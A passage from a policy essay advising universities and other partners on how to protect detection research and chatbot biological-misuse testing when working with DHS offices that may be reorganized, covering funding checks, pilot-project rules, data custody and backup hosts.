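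This approach would have worked reasonably well for the detection half of the example, because its funding and purpose could be transferred elsewhere, even if the team had to introduce itself again. It would have failed for the misuse tests, because there was a name but no actual program.

### The case for short products

A partner can also use work the office finished, such as its six-month report on AI, which stayed public after the order behind it and the office were gone. The office's longest stretch of guaranteed funding after May 2024 was about six and a half months, from March to September 2025, so a six-month project was about the longest that would have fitted between two deadlines.

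Some work is hard to divide into short projects. A sensor that confuses germs with pollen or diesel exhaust needs at least a year of background readings before anyone can trust it. Local officials in the office's programs valued steady contact, which a series of short contracts tends to interrupt. The results of short projects can also go unused, because an office that closes cannot keep pressing others to act on its recommendations.

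This would still have been the best plan for the misuse tests. The team would have finished a first set by November 2024, before the change of president, and kept it at the university. It could then have repeated the tests on newer models with another partner, or with private money, whatever happened at DHS. Repeating the tests is the expensive step, and the plan works only if somebody agrees at the start to pay for it.

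The detection work needed a longer commitment, and it was better to rely on the program while preparing for another office or agency to take it over. Trusting the office with the whole project, or avoiding it entirely, would have been wrong for half of the work.

### Checks before signing

A partner could have foreseen most of the kinds of problems in the example, though not when they would happen. Before signing with any DHS office, including those that took over the countering-WMD office's work, a partner can check five things.

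A partner should first ask the agency's lawyers exactly which provision authorizes the work and when it expires, because the US Code alone may not settle the legal basis. The provision that let DHS break up the office was one of 117 administrative and general provisions in the fiscal 2026 act, the most since at least fiscal 2015 according to Legis1, a website that covers Congress. In May 2024 the lawyers would have found the question awkward, and even a vague answer would have been informative.

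The team should next check the program's funding line and find out how long the agency can use the money. A program with its own line in the explanatory statement is more likely to survive a transfer than an activity that a manager pays for out of general running costs. Section 106 of the U.S. Senate's *Homeland Security and Further Additional Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026), the text that became law, now adds requirements for new pilot projects that use more than ten full-time staff or at least $5 million. Before committing money to one, DHS must document measurable objectives, a method of assessment, a cost estimate, milestones and a projected end date. Within 90 days of the pilot's end, it must tell the appropriations committees about any plan to make the work permanent.

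Smaller pilots and those that an outside body runs under a grant are exempt, but the list is still worth copying into any agreement. In the example, if the first set of tests had had a written end date, the team would have had to decide early what it could finish.

Under section 101, DHS had until 15 October 2026 to give its Inspector General a list of all grants and contracts it awarded without open competition in fiscal 2025 and 2026. The Inspector General is to report on them by 15 February 2027. A university that received one of these awards should keep a record of why DHS chose it.

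The project also needs a named owner, preferably two, and the agreement should say which post takes over if both leave. Staffing figures for the whole department, such as the 1 percent loss that American University (2026) reported for DHS, do not help predict whether the owners will stay. The law requires DHS to send the appropriations committees monthly staffing figures for individual programs, so committee staff may be able to answer staffing questions that the agency will not.

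Records and data are easy to neglect while relations are good, so the agreement should specify who holds the test questions, results, software and sensor data, and what happens to them if the office closes. The team should keep a complete copy if security rules allow, and otherwise name the laboratory or federal office that will. The notes should be good enough for someone unfamiliar with the project to use, since such a person may well take over after a reorganization.

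Finally, the project should have a second host institution that does not depend on the same decisions as the first. In 2024 the Commerce Department would have been a poor backup for DHS, even if it looked sensible, because both relied heavily on President Biden's directives for this work. A university, a foundation or a state health department would have shared less of that risk, although none could easily replace access to classified information.

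Arnold and Mauroni doubt that the present political climate will allow the government to restore lost offices, and recommend clearer collaborations with companies and researchers instead. They also think hypothetical AI-enabled weapons get too much attention compared with the chemical weapons Russia is already using in Ukraine. Many organizations, including some that share their doubts about AI, could take over software that also detects natural outbreaks. Far fewer could take over tests of whether a chatbot can help a novice make a biological agent, so planners who think those tests are worthwhile need to settle who would take them over before the work begins.
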